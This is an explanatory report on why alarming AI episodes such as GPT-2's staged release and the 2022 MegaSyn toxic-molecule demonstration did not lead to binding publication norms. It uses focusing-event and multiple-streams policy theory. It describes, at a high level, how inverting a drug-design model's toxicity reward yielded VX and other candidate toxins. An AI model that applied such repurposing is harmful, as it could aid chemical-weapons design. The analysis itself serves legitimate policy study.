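# Why GPT-2, AI-designed toxins and bioweapon uplift studies did not lead to binding limits on AI publication

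## What is a focusing event, and what would count as a binding publication norm?

Publication restraint is the practice of withholding some or all of a research result to prevent misuse. Three well-known episodes in artificial intelligence (AI) caused alarm and led people to call for more restraint. In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that writes text by predicting the next word), but at first withheld the full version. In 2022 researchers at a drug-discovery company reported that their software, built to find medicines, would also propose nerve agents. Since 2023 several groups have measured how far language models help people towards biological weapons. None of these episodes led to a field-wide rule, in law or anywhere else, against publishing certain kinds of AI research.

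Whether that is surprising depends on how alarming events normally affect policy. Political scientists have studied this for forty years, mostly by looking at disasters.

### Focusing events

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda. He used it loosely to mean a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-tech medicine. Thomas Birkland limited the term to disasters in *After Disaster* (1997). He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and defined focusing events narrowly enough to measure them.

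*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, quotes that definition in full. A focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, mainly on one area or one "community of interest", meaning people who share a stake in something wherever they live. Policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously".

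Suddenness matters because it leaves nobody time to prepare. Defenders of the status quo cannot get their version of the story out beforehand. Birkland (2019) points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that campaigners cannot schedule the event either, as they can a protest rally. When officials and the public hear the news together, officials also lose their head start in deciding how to present it. Birkland illustrates the importance of place and rarity with the Exxon Valdez, the tanker that spilled its oil in Alaska in 1989. He thinks the same spill on a heavily industrial coast might have looked like just another case of environmental damage.

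For AI, the most important part of the definition is that an event can qualify without hurting anyone if it shows people a possible future harm. A laboratory demonstration is therefore eligible. But Birkland measured the size of events by counting things like deaths and property damage, which a demonstration doesn't cause, and most of the evidence about the effects of focusing events comes from cases with visible damage.

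The definition also excludes some cases one would expect it to include. DeLeo and colleagues tested COVID-19 against it and found a poor fit, because the pandemic came on slowly, experts had expected one, and it spread everywhere. COVID-19 still took over the agendas of Congress and the press. Officials more often learn of slow problems through what Kingdon called indicators, statistics that accumulate until someone acts on them. The boundary between indicators and focusing events is blurry, since numbers that climb fast enough, such as those of the 2014 Ebola epidemic, can affect a government much as an earthquake does. A series of studies on AI and biological weapons, each with its own percentages, may be closer to an indicator than to an event.

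Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell when an event happens how much attention it will hold or whether it will change anything. He calls his theory "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it explains events afterwards, and he looks for their effects over about two years. The word "potential" also avoids a circular argument. If only events that changed policy counted, focusing events would change policy by definition, and the data would exclude every alarm that had no effect. Including potential events lets researchers compare GPT-2 with an oil spill and ask why the outcomes differed.

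Many events on that list do not lead to new policy. School shootings in the United States, for example, draw attention but do not often change policy. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to the bitterness of the dispute, in which each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem. They also cite research suggesting that accumulated experience, rather than one-off events, tends to make new policy possible. Birkland had reported in 1998 that events do not automatically lead to change. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, writes that the effect depends on existing public interest, clear causes and harms, and organised groups ready to mobilise. Chatham House, a London think tank, has drawn up a similar list for a future AI crisis.

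### Three streams and a window

Kingdon's larger theory covers what an event has to combine with to affect policy. He based it on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. He described policymaking as three streams that run mostly independently.

The problem stream holds the issues that compete for officials' attention. Focusing events belong here, along with indicators and feedback from existing programmes. The solution stream (Kingdon calls it the "policy stream") holds proposals, which researchers, congressional staff and interest-group analysts draft, circulate and revise, often for years before anyone in power asks for them. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what organised interests want, and how elected officials perceive the national mood.

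A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and political will coincide, so that a rule can pass. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write in *Multiple streams analysis* that many such windows open and most close before anyone uses them. Attention usually moves to the next problem faster than anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so the solution has to exist already. It also has to be workable, acceptable to specialists, tolerable in cost and something the public and elected officials might go along with. Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may give a problem sustained attention only once they know a solution is available. Someone then has to connect the problem to the solution. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs, and they may be politicians, lobbyists or academics who have a favourite proposal and the patience to wait.

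An issue can reach the agenda with a lot of attention and still not produce a rule. Signé describes later work that splits the policy window in two. An "agenda window" links a problem to a proposal, and in a separate "decision window" the proposal faces vetoes, party discipline and the vote count.

The Exxon Valdez spill shows how a problem, an existing solution and favourable politics can combine to produce a law. The problem came on March 24, 1989, when the tanker released almost 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, the largest US spill up to then. The bill that became the Oil Pollution Act had been introduced in the House on March 16, eight days before the spill, according to a timeline in *30 Years Ago* by NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. Work on such a law had begun about a decade earlier, as Mulkern (2010) reported in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*, but had stalled over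 whether federal law should override the states' own rules. The politics were favourable too. A policy analyst told Mulkern that President George H. W. Bush wanted environmental achievements for his re-election campaign, and an industry lawyer remembered companies and environmental groups as fairly united. Even so, the act took almost seventeen months to become law. It passed 99–0 in the Senate and 360–0 in the House in the final votes, and Bush signed it on August 18, 1990.

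Kurtz (2004), in *Coastal Oil Pollution*, warns against giving the spill all the credit, since it combined with other short- and long-term pressures. NOAA's timeline partly supports this. Three more spills came within two days in June 1989, and others followed while the bill was in Congress. The pressure for the bill seems to have come from accumulated experience as much as from a single shock.

Mulkern was writing in August 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon rig had exploded in the Gulf of Mexico that April and caused another spill. The problem was obvious, there was a bill, and Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress. But the Senate leader had just postponed the vote because Republicans and some Democrats from oil states opposed lifting the limit on what companies pay for damage. The problem and the solution were both present, but the politics stream did not align with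 them.

Kingdon's framework is better at explaining than at predicting. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, repeat the complaint that scholars who use Kingdon's terms do not always share his definitions. A resourceful analyst can also attribute any failure to a missing stream. The remedy is to ask questions that can be checked, such as whether a draft rule existed before the event, who would have enforced it, and which people with a vote wanted it.

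### What a researcher can hold back

A rule on publication also needs an object, and "publishing an AI result" can mean releasing several different things.

- The paper is the account of what the researchers did and found.
- The method is the recipe, in enough detail for someone else to follow. A paper can appear with the recipe left vague.
- Code is the set of programs that carry the method out.
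- Data can mean what a model learned from, or what it produced, such as a list of molecules.
- Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run the model and alter it, which includes stripping out its safeguards.
- A single finding is one fact that may fit in a sentence, for example which encryption algorithm has a weakness.

A rule on one of these need not affect the others. If a government forbade companies to release the weights of their strongest models, their researchers could still publish the paper and the method, and a competitor with enough computing power could train something similar. If journals refused any paper with a dangerous method in it, a company could still post weights on its own website. OpenAI treated the paper and the model differently in 2019, when it published a paper on GPT-2 but withheld the largest model.

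How much a restriction achieves depends on what outsiders can rebuild from the parts that are public. Model weights are expensive to rebuild, so withholding them delays others even when the paper is public. A single finding is easy to copy, and even a vague description of it helps others, because once they know a weakness exists, they have a reason to search for it.

Two other kinds of restriction are easy to confuse with limits on publication. Managed access lets only approved users work with a model or dataset, but the paper about it can still be published. A limit on research stops the work itself, so there is nothing to publish.

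### How binding is binding?

Restraint in publishing can come from anything between one person's conscience and a criminal statute. These rules differ in whom they apply to and what happens to someone who ignores them.

| Source of the restraint | Whom it reaches | Cost of ignoring it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One author's choice | That author | None | No |
| Company policy | The company's staff | Discipline or dismissal | No |
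| Community guidance | The whole field, in principle | Disapproval | No |
| Conference or journal condition | Everyone who submits there | Rejection or retraction | Yes, if the field's main venues share it |
| Funder's condition | Everyone who takes the money | Loss of the grant | Yes, if the funder pays for much of the field |
| Law | Everyone in the jurisdiction | Fines, prison or loss of a licence | Yes |

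In the rest of this report, a binding publication norm is a rule on what may be published that applies across a field and carries a penalty. Conference and journal conditions count as binding under this definition. Community guidance does not, because it applies across a field but carries no penalty. Company policy does not either, because its penalty applies only within the company and the managers who wrote it can drop it at any time.

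Counting only laws as binding norms would make their absence much less interesting, because legislatures rarely tell scientists what to publish. It would also miss the pressure researchers actually feel, since a rejected paper or a lost grant can matter more to a career than a fine. If one company's policy counted, OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 would be a binding norm, although it bound nobody outside OpenAI. The rule must also require authors to leave something out. A conference that penalizes authors for omitting a paragraph on possible misuse still lets them publish the dangerous method.

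People discussing limits on publication often cite two older cases. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, and disclosing it can lead to prison. In 2011, a US advisory board asked two journals to omit from two papers on H5N1 bird flu how researchers had made the virus spread between ferrets. The board then reversed itself, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

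A government request is harder to classify. In a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post on December 7, 2026, as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two people familiar with the matter said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research because the National Security Agency, the US code-breaking service, asked them to. No one has described a penalty for refusing, so the request does not count as binding, even if three companies that comply with it publish no more than they would under a statute. The agency was also considering a requirement that it see significant code-breaking findings first. That would come close to prepublication review, in which an outside body, often a government agency, examines a manuscript before it may appear. Reuters could not determine whether the agency meant its proposals as formal requirements, or who would enforce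 them.

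## What did withholding GPT-2 achieve?

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 voluntarily. It announced the decision on February 14, 2019, in the same post that introduced the model, and released the full version almost nine months later. By then two recent master's students had already published a copy. The delay gave researchers time to study the model and led a few other laboratories to be more careful for a while, but it imposed no obligations on them.

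### Nine months of releases

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict text from 8 million web pages, chosen from links that Reddit users had upvoted. Rebecca Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, recalls the best-known sample, a coherent nine-paragraph news article that the model wrote when given two sentences about unicorns living in the Andes. But only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on familiar topics such as Brexit, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

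OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text from that version, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It said it was worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, such as misleading news articles, spam, phishing messages and posts impersonating real people.

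In its post, OpenAI called the decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. The post does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which has been associated with GPT-2 ever since. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it wanted to keep their number small at first so that the field had time to discuss what to do. It did not propose limits on the research itself, and thought nobody could control work this fundamental without slowing down AI as a whole.

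In May the company gave its approach a name, staged release. This means publishing larger versions of a model step by step, with time in between to look for misuse. The sizes below count the model's weights, also called parameters. (OpenAI at first gave the two smallest as 117 and 345 million.)

| 2019 | Size of the version released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper and the code for generating text |
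| May | 355 million | A large collection of GPT-2's outputs, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | A report on the findings so far, and a model contract for sharing unreleased systems |
| November | 1,558 million | A detector for GPT-2's text, and a note on the model's biases |

OpenAI combined the staged release with managed access. From May it offered the larger versions to partners working on defences, and by August four research institutions were analysing the full model. The last release came on November 5, according to the AI news site Synced (2019). Other groups had built bigger language models by then, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, partly to give later developers one complete example of a staged release.

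### What OpenAI learned in the meantime

OpenAI wanted to know whether readers would believe GPT-2's text, whether software could recognise it as machine-written, and whether anyone was misusing it. It published its findings in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* in August 2019 and revised the paper that November.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, working with OpenAI, tested whether people found GPT-2's news articles credible. In one group, 72% did, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. That is a striking result for such a crude model, but OpenAI explained in a footnote that a person had generated the samples and picked which ones to show, to imitate how a disinformation team would work. The 72% therefore measures the model and a human editor together. It is weaker evidence about the original fear, which was of text produced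 in bulk, because an editor who reads everything limits how much can be produced.

A later Cornell survey had people rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model out of ten, with 200 respondents for each version. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI concluded that the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the 774-million version's, and counted this in favour of releasing the full model. In August it had said that the earlier results made it more cautious.

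The reasoning is sound but incomplete, and it shows a weakness of staged release. A developer compares each new version with the one already public, so it can take several small steps without ever asking whether the total change is acceptable. The score rose by 0.84 points from the medium model to the full one, and most of that rise came with the version OpenAI had released in August. OpenAI never named a score in its posts that would have stopped a release.

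Detecting machine-written text went worse. In August, OpenAI put the accuracy of automatic detectors at low-to-mid-90s per cent and estimated that a working system would need 99.9% or more. That gap makes a large difference to the number of false alarms. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which machines wrote 10,000, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so more than four in five flagged posts would be false alarms. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990.

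OpenAI's own detector, released in November, recognised about 95% of the full model's output. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a particular kind of text, made its output harder to detect. OpenAI also found that detectors worked better when trained on the output of larger models, which was a reason to give outsiders the full model. But publishing the detector also let anyone trying to evade it practise against it.

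Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could be misused. They fine-tuned it on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing and got synthetic propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. A state's disinformation office, for instance, would be unlikely to discuss its tools where OpenAI could read about them.

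This result is too weak to support the claim, which people have since made, that the alarm was baseless. For most of those nine months the public had only the smaller versions, so the absence of misuse could not show that the full model was harmless. It also could not show that withholding the model had prevented anything. Showing that would have required evidence that somebody wanted the full model for a bad purpose and could not get it, and nobody found any.

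### Two students and $50,000 of computing

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of copying GPT-2 (Howard, 2019, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*). The previous GPT model had taken eight graphics chips a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so he estimated that renting 80 chips for a month would cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Buying eight chips and training for ten months would cost about $20,000. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

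In August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they had trained at Brown University. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues say the work was done by two master's students with no experience in language modelling. They put the computing at about $50,000 at cloud prices, though Google had provided it through a programme for researchers.

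OpenAI had withheld its training data, so the students rebuilt it. Like OpenAI, they collected links that Reddit users had voted up. They then extracted the text from the pages and removed duplicates. They didn't know exactly how OpenAI had filtered its pages, and they say they tried several times to ask but got no useful answer. Their model still performed about as well as the original on most standard tests of how well a model predicts text. They published the rebuilt dataset too.

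The training code came from Grover, a similar model for generating and detecting fake news. Its developers, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had held back their largest version, partly because they found OpenAI's argument persuasive. But they had published their code, and with a few changes it could be combined with what OpenAI had published to train a substitute for the model OpenAI was withholding.

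Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate, also trained a model the size of the full GPT-2 and announced that he would release it in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after talking to the company and to other researchers. Crootof treats his decision as a sign that norms were taking hold, because Leahy said he wanted to help establish them. But Leahy gave up less than her account suggests. In an *Addendum* to his announcement, he reported that his model was much weaker than OpenAI's, although he had used at least as much hardware. On one common test, where a lower score is better, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his model scored 109. He doubted that his model wrote better than the small version of GPT-2 that was already public. However, he thought its faults were easy to fix and that a stranger could use it as a shortcut to a better model.

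OpenAI was still fairly optimistic in August. It knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-sized copy at the time of its post. OpenAI took this as evidence that coordination was difficult but possible. Part of the difficulty was that it was often unclear whom to approach at another organisation about a system it had not announced. The students, however, released their model before the end of the month.

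One laboratory acting alone could therefore achieve a delay of about six months, at a time when building a replacement model cost about as much as a new car. Howard had called such a delay "breathing room" and thought it worth having. For at least the last two months that OpenAI withheld the model, anyone could download a near-equivalent.

### Publicity stunt or rehearsal?

Early opinion divided largely by profession. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled at the end of the year that many machine-learning researchers had been critical, while people in AI policy were mostly pleased. Some of those who were pleased did not think GPT-2 was especially risky, but liked the idea of starting with an easy case.

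Critics most often accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get press coverage. They said GPT-2 was mainly a bigger version of an earlier model, with no new idea in it. Howard also saw no real leap in the algorithm, but he thought researchers were judging the work as an academic paper while the public was reacting to what the model could do. He had been warning about such models for some time, and few people had paid attention until they saw one working.

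A more serious objection was that machine-learning researchers expect to share code and models so that others can check the results. Some commentators suggested that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI". Withholding also hurts people unequally, because a government that wants to interfere in an election can find $100,000, as Howard pointed out, while a small research group often cannot. Cohen argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for recognising the text they generate, so withholding them slowed defenders more than copyists.

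OpenAI gave defenders some of what they needed without releasing the full model publicly. It shared the model with four partner institutions and published hundreds of thousands of its outputs, which are enough for some work on detection. This helped the partners more than anyone else. OpenAI's own finding that detectors trained on a larger model's text work better gives Cohen's point some support, but the published outputs already included text from the full model.

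Defenders replied that the field had no habit of restraint and needed practice. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people relied heavily on social media for the truth. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that if researchers ever built a machine with general intelligence, they would need past cases to learn from, and that somebody had to create the first ones.

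Some observers had mixed views. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip company Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good in this case because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might be useful as a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised the intention but wondered whether it had needed so much fanfare. These seem the fairest verdicts of the time. The staged release could serve as a rehearsal and also attract publicity, and OpenAI could have believed in the risk while welcoming the coverage.

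Crootof wanted to move the argument away from OpenAI's motives. She wrote that, whether or not GPT-2 deserved to be withheld, AI researchers had no shared view of what they owed the public before publishing, and each laboratory was deciding for itself. She proposed norms for the whole field, under which researchers would ask who might be hurt, how badly, how soon and how permanently, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. They would also weigh the benefits lost by withholding research.

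She considered two objections to her proposal. One was that companies would cite safety as an excuse to protect trade secrets. She replied that a developer can describe what a system does, and explain why it is withholding part of it, without releasing everything. Outsiders can then judge the explanation and ridicule a bad one. This works better for some claims than for others. Anyone could read GPT-2's samples and judge them, but only OpenAI and its partners could test the full model.

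The other objection was that nobody can take back a publication, so when the harm is unknown, caution seems always to mean not publishing, and research would stop. Crootof accepted that there is no formula for this. She wanted researchers to agree on principles beforehand, so that whoever is about to profit from a release doesn't improvise them. Her list has no thresholds, however, so two honest researchers could apply it to GPT-2 and disagree. She also left open whether the authors, their institution, an independent board or a government should decide.

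She suggested mostly incentives for enforcement. Governments and foundations could make grants conditional on a risk assessment, tax breaks could reward careful work, and the law could hold developers liable for harm. Conferences could also ask about risks during peer review, the only one of these suggestions that came close to reaching the whole field.

### From a dinner to a checklist

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, co-hosted a dinner with OpenAI in early 2019 to discuss publication norms. By June the two were working together on questions that researchers might ask before they publish. In 2021 the Partnership issued six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*.

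The Partnership's six recommendations are mild. It asks researchers to say more in their papers about how they did the work and what harm it might cause. It asks heads of laboratories to consider possible harms early in a project and to commend staff who point them out. It asks conferences and journals to make discussion of these harms part of peer review, and to review risky papers separately. The recommendations don't specify any kind of result that researchers should withhold. The Partnership has no power over anyone's publications, so authors can ignore all six without penalty.

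In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring every submission to include a statement on the work's broader impact, including its ethical aspects and consequences for society. GPT-2 was one of several causes. A group of computer scientists had proposed using peer review in this way in 2018, before the model existed, and researchers were also worried about bias and surveillance. The organisers reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, for example if its main purpose was to cause injury.

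A checklist replaced the separate statement in 2021. As of the 2025 conference, authors use it to report whether they discuss harmful as well as beneficial effects, and whether they describe safeguards for releasing any model or dataset with a high risk of misuse. The checklist's examples of these include language models. The organisers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but authors may answer "no" to a question if they give a reason.

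Ethics review is the stricter part. A reviewer worried about a paper can refer it to separate ethics reviewers, who advise the organisers, and the organisers can reject it. In 2020, 13 of more than 9,000 submissions went to ethics review, and the organisers rejected four on ethical grounds. They accepted others on condition that the authors revise them, in some cases by removing a dataset.

NeurIPS can reject a paper on ethical grounds, which is a real penalty but not a binding publication norm. The checklist only requires authors to add material. Ethics reviewers can make them remove material, but only case by case, because the field has no rule on which results are too dangerous to publish. A rejected author can still post the same paper online. OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper on its own website, where no conference's rules would have applied.

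### GPT-2 as precedent and as false alarm

For several years most developers instead tested their models, added safeguards and released them, or sold access while keeping the weights. Then, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* found no earlier case, except GPT-2, of a major developer judging a system too dangerous for the public.

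The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* presents the withholding of GPT-2 as a precedent that the industry dropped and Anthropic revived. OpenAI's evidence in 2019 was fluent samples and a forecast of what people might do with them, whereas Anthropic could point to thousands of serious flaws that its model had already found in real software, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

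The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus draws the opposite lesson. Several people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, including Clark and Dario Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus accuses them of running the same "Scare, hype, release" routine for seven years. As evidence, he says Anthropic put a Mythos model on general sale about two months after calling it too dangerous. But he omits that the general public got Fable 5, a related model with extra safeguards, while Mythos itself remained limited to vetted organisations, as Masnick and Gellis (2026) report on the technology blog Techdirt.

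"False alarm" is a fair description of the headlines about GPT-2, but it is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had said in its original post that it might be wrong. Clark has since been more critical of the decision. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him as saying that people who forecast AI risks are often right about what will happen but have a poor record on when, on what scale and how badly. Clark considers this a serious problem for anyone who uses such a forecast to justify policy now, and he warns that governments seldom give up powers once they have them. He still stands by one request from 2019, that governments should systematically monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society, which they could do without stopping anyone from publishing.

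## What did the 2022 toxic-molecule demonstration show, and who acted on it?

The second warning came from a drug company. In March 2022 four researchers reported in Nature Machine Intelligence that a program for designing medicines had produced thousands of structures for molecules likely to be deadly after they changed its goal. One was VX, a nerve agent that can kill a person with a few milligrams. The researchers made none of the molecules and kept the list to themselves. Officials in Washington, Paris and The Hague wanted to hear about the work, but the briefings, conferences and advisory reports that followed put no limit on publication.

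### An invitation from Spiez

Spiez Laboratory is the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Every two years it holds a conference where scientists and arms-control specialists discuss how new technology might affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. In 2021 it invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that looks for treatments for rare and neglected diseases. It asked the company to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI.

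The company had never considered this. Its staff had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins, but almost entirely on computers, and they thought of security as a problem for people who handle dangerous material. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, was late in preparing the talk. On August 27, about two weeks before the conference, he emailed his colleague Fabio Urbina to ask for examples of misuse and suggested trying VX. In *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*, a talk for a US government agency, Ekins (2024) explained that he thought of VX because the company already had a Pentagon-funded project on how the body breaks down pesticides and nerve agents.

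The company's program, MegaSyn, generates molecular structures. Other models score each one based on its predicted properties, and MegaSyn learns to generate more structures like those that scored well. Normally a molecule gains points if the models predict that it will act on the cause of a disease, and loses points if they predict that it will be toxic. For the exercise, Urbina and Ekins rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalising it.

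The rest was close to the company's ordinary work. Some drugs for Alzheimer's disease act on the same enzyme as VX, and the company had already used MegaSyn to look for such drugs. Urbina said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the similarity felt "a little surreal."

In less than six hours, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' chosen score. They included VX and several other known chemical weapons, which the researchers recognised by checking public databases. None of these agents was in the training data. Many of the other molecules were new, and the models predicted that many of those would be more toxic than VX.

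### How good is the evidence?

VX is the best evidence that the method works, because chemists already know how toxic it is. But its appearance is a little less surprising given that the researchers had deliberately steered the search towards molecules like it. Rosenzweig (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons*, wrote that they "started from scratch", which is true of the training data but not of the search.

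The evidence on the new molecules is weaker. The researchers compared them with VX by predicted LD50, the dose that would kill half of a group of test animals. The prediction model was trained mainly on pesticides, environmental toxins and drugs. The researchers reported that the new molecules had quite different properties from anything in the training data, and such models are usually least reliable on unfamiliar molecules. Some of the new molecules may well be deadlier than VX, but nobody knows which ones or how many, so 40,000 is not a count of new nerve agents.

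*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer drug design, gives a roughly accurate account of the result. The exercise showed that people can easily redirect a program built for medicine to generate a great many candidate toxins, but not that any particular candidate is toxic.

Turning a structure on a screen into a weapon also takes several more steps. Somebody has to work out how to make the molecule and obtain the chemicals it is made from, some of which governments control. They then have to produce enough of it without poisoning themselves, keep it from breaking down, and deliver it to its victims. The researchers had not checked whether anyone could make the new molecules. Margaret Kosal, a chemist who works on weapons policy, says in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (2024) that such substances are hard to make and handle even when they are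 well known. She thinks new ones are harder, because nobody has studied how they behave.

Chris von Csefalvay, a computational epidemiologist, published the most detailed criticism, *A different shade of grey* (2022), a month after the paper came out. He agreed that anyone could repurpose drug-design software in this way, but put the chance of an AI-designed agent becoming a real threat at "very, very low". No model could reliably predict whether a molecule was practical to make at scale, and many promising drugs had failed for that reason. A weapon also needs physical properties that a toxicity score doesn't measure. He saw no demand for a deadlier agent because existing ones are deadly enough, and he expected the standard antidotes to work against any new agent that attacked the same enzyme.

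In *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, published by Asimov Press, Chris Bassil compared designing poisons with developing drugs. Designing a molecule is one early step in developing a drug, which is partly why AI had not yet produced miracle cures, and Bassil thought it would probably not produce apocalyptic poisons soon either. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, things that looked possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice.

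Rosenzweig, a former US homeland security official, disagreed. Drug companies routinely make AI-generated molecules, and he saw no reason why toxins should be harder to make. The researchers similarly noted that hundreds of companies will make molecules to order, with few checks. These are fair points about synthesis, but they don't address handling, large-scale production or delivery.

Much of the disagreement depends on who the attacker is. A government with a weapons programme has the chemists, but it can already make VX or something like it. A list of structures would not give a small group the chemists it lacks. The new molecules would therefore help a fairly narrow set of people. The researchers also worried that the list might contain an agent that existing controls did not cover, which would make it more useful to an attacker. However, Ekins reported in his 2024 talk that all the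 compounds fell under the existing schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the lists of chemicals that the treaty's members have to monitor.

Many critics had asked what the exercise was worth if nobody had made the molecules. Ekins replied in a blog post, *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, that rediscovering VX was validation enough and a good place to stop. He added that the drug industry is under pressure to make and test whatever AI proposes, and that another company might not stop.

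He and Urbina already wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line by running the program at all. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right to stop once they had shown a potential threat. The argument could not be settled, because the sceptics wanted evidence that the molecules would work, and getting it required making and testing new nerve agents. In earlier disputes over dual-use research (research that can be used for good or harm), scientists had made something physical, such as a poliovirus or an altered strain of bird flu. Ekins pointed out that his company had only used a computer.

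### What the authors held back

Urbina and Ekins wrote the paper with two arms control specialists, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. They published an account of the exercise, the idea behind it and a summary chart of the results. They withheld the molecules and part of the method, which only the journal's reviewers could see. MegaSyn was a commercial product, and Ekins said at the time that the company had not yet licensed it to anyone. People emailed to ask for the molecules, and he said the company would never share them.

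According to Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the authors first censored the manuscript themselves, then Spiez reviewed and approved it, and then the editor and reviewers removed more. Science had already rejected the paper. Publication took five months, and the journal that accepted it released it by accident before telling the authors, who found out when blogs picked it up. To make up for the mistake, the journal made the paper free to read for a month.

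A government laboratory examined the manuscript before it was published, which resembles prepublication review. But one of the laboratory's own staff was an author, and the journal was using its judgement on a single paper. Neither the laboratory nor the journal set a rule for other teams with similar results.

The cuts may not have achieved much. The central idea fits in a sentence, and von Csefalvay thought almost everyone in the field already knew it. He estimated that a specialist could repurpose a model in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing, whereas copying GPT-2 cost about $50,000. If he was right, the missing details would hardly have delayed an expert. Withholding the molecules did more because it denied outsiders a ready-made list, although anyone who could not have produced the list would also have had trouble using it.

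The authors said they published mainly because the software and data were already public and their own profession had barely discussed the danger. They hoped the paper would be a "wake-up call". Publishing makes sense if the people most able to misuse the idea already knew it, because the paper would then mostly inform those who might guard against it. The case is weaker if the publicity attracted people who would never have thought of using AI this way, and nobody has measured either effect.

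Von Csefalvay worried more about regulators. He feared that headlines about killer molecules would lead to rules that hindered honest chemists without stopping a determined government. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology helped to make weapons.

The Economist, the Financial Times and the Washington Post covered the demonstration. Ekins attributed some of the attention to timing, because the paper appeared a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when people were already worried about chemical weapons. In his slides he was less sure about the exercise than he had been in 2022. He credited publication with getting more people to engage with dual use, but asked, "should it have even happened?"

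### What the authors wanted instead

The paper mainly proposed managed access to models and did not propose a halt to publishing. The example was GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which OpenAI had first offered through a waiting list. Users would send requests to a model through an online interface without receiving a copy of it, and developers would share code and data only on request. Ekins told Scientific American that such an interface could limit how many molecules a person generated and steer the results away from toxic ones.

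The authors also wanted companies to agree on a code of conduct, drawing on the Hague Ethical Guidelines, a set of principles for responsible chemistry. They suggested a hotline for reporting anyone designing toxic molecules without a medical purpose. They asked universities to teach more ethics, particularly to computing students, who may never have heard of the chemical weapons treaty.

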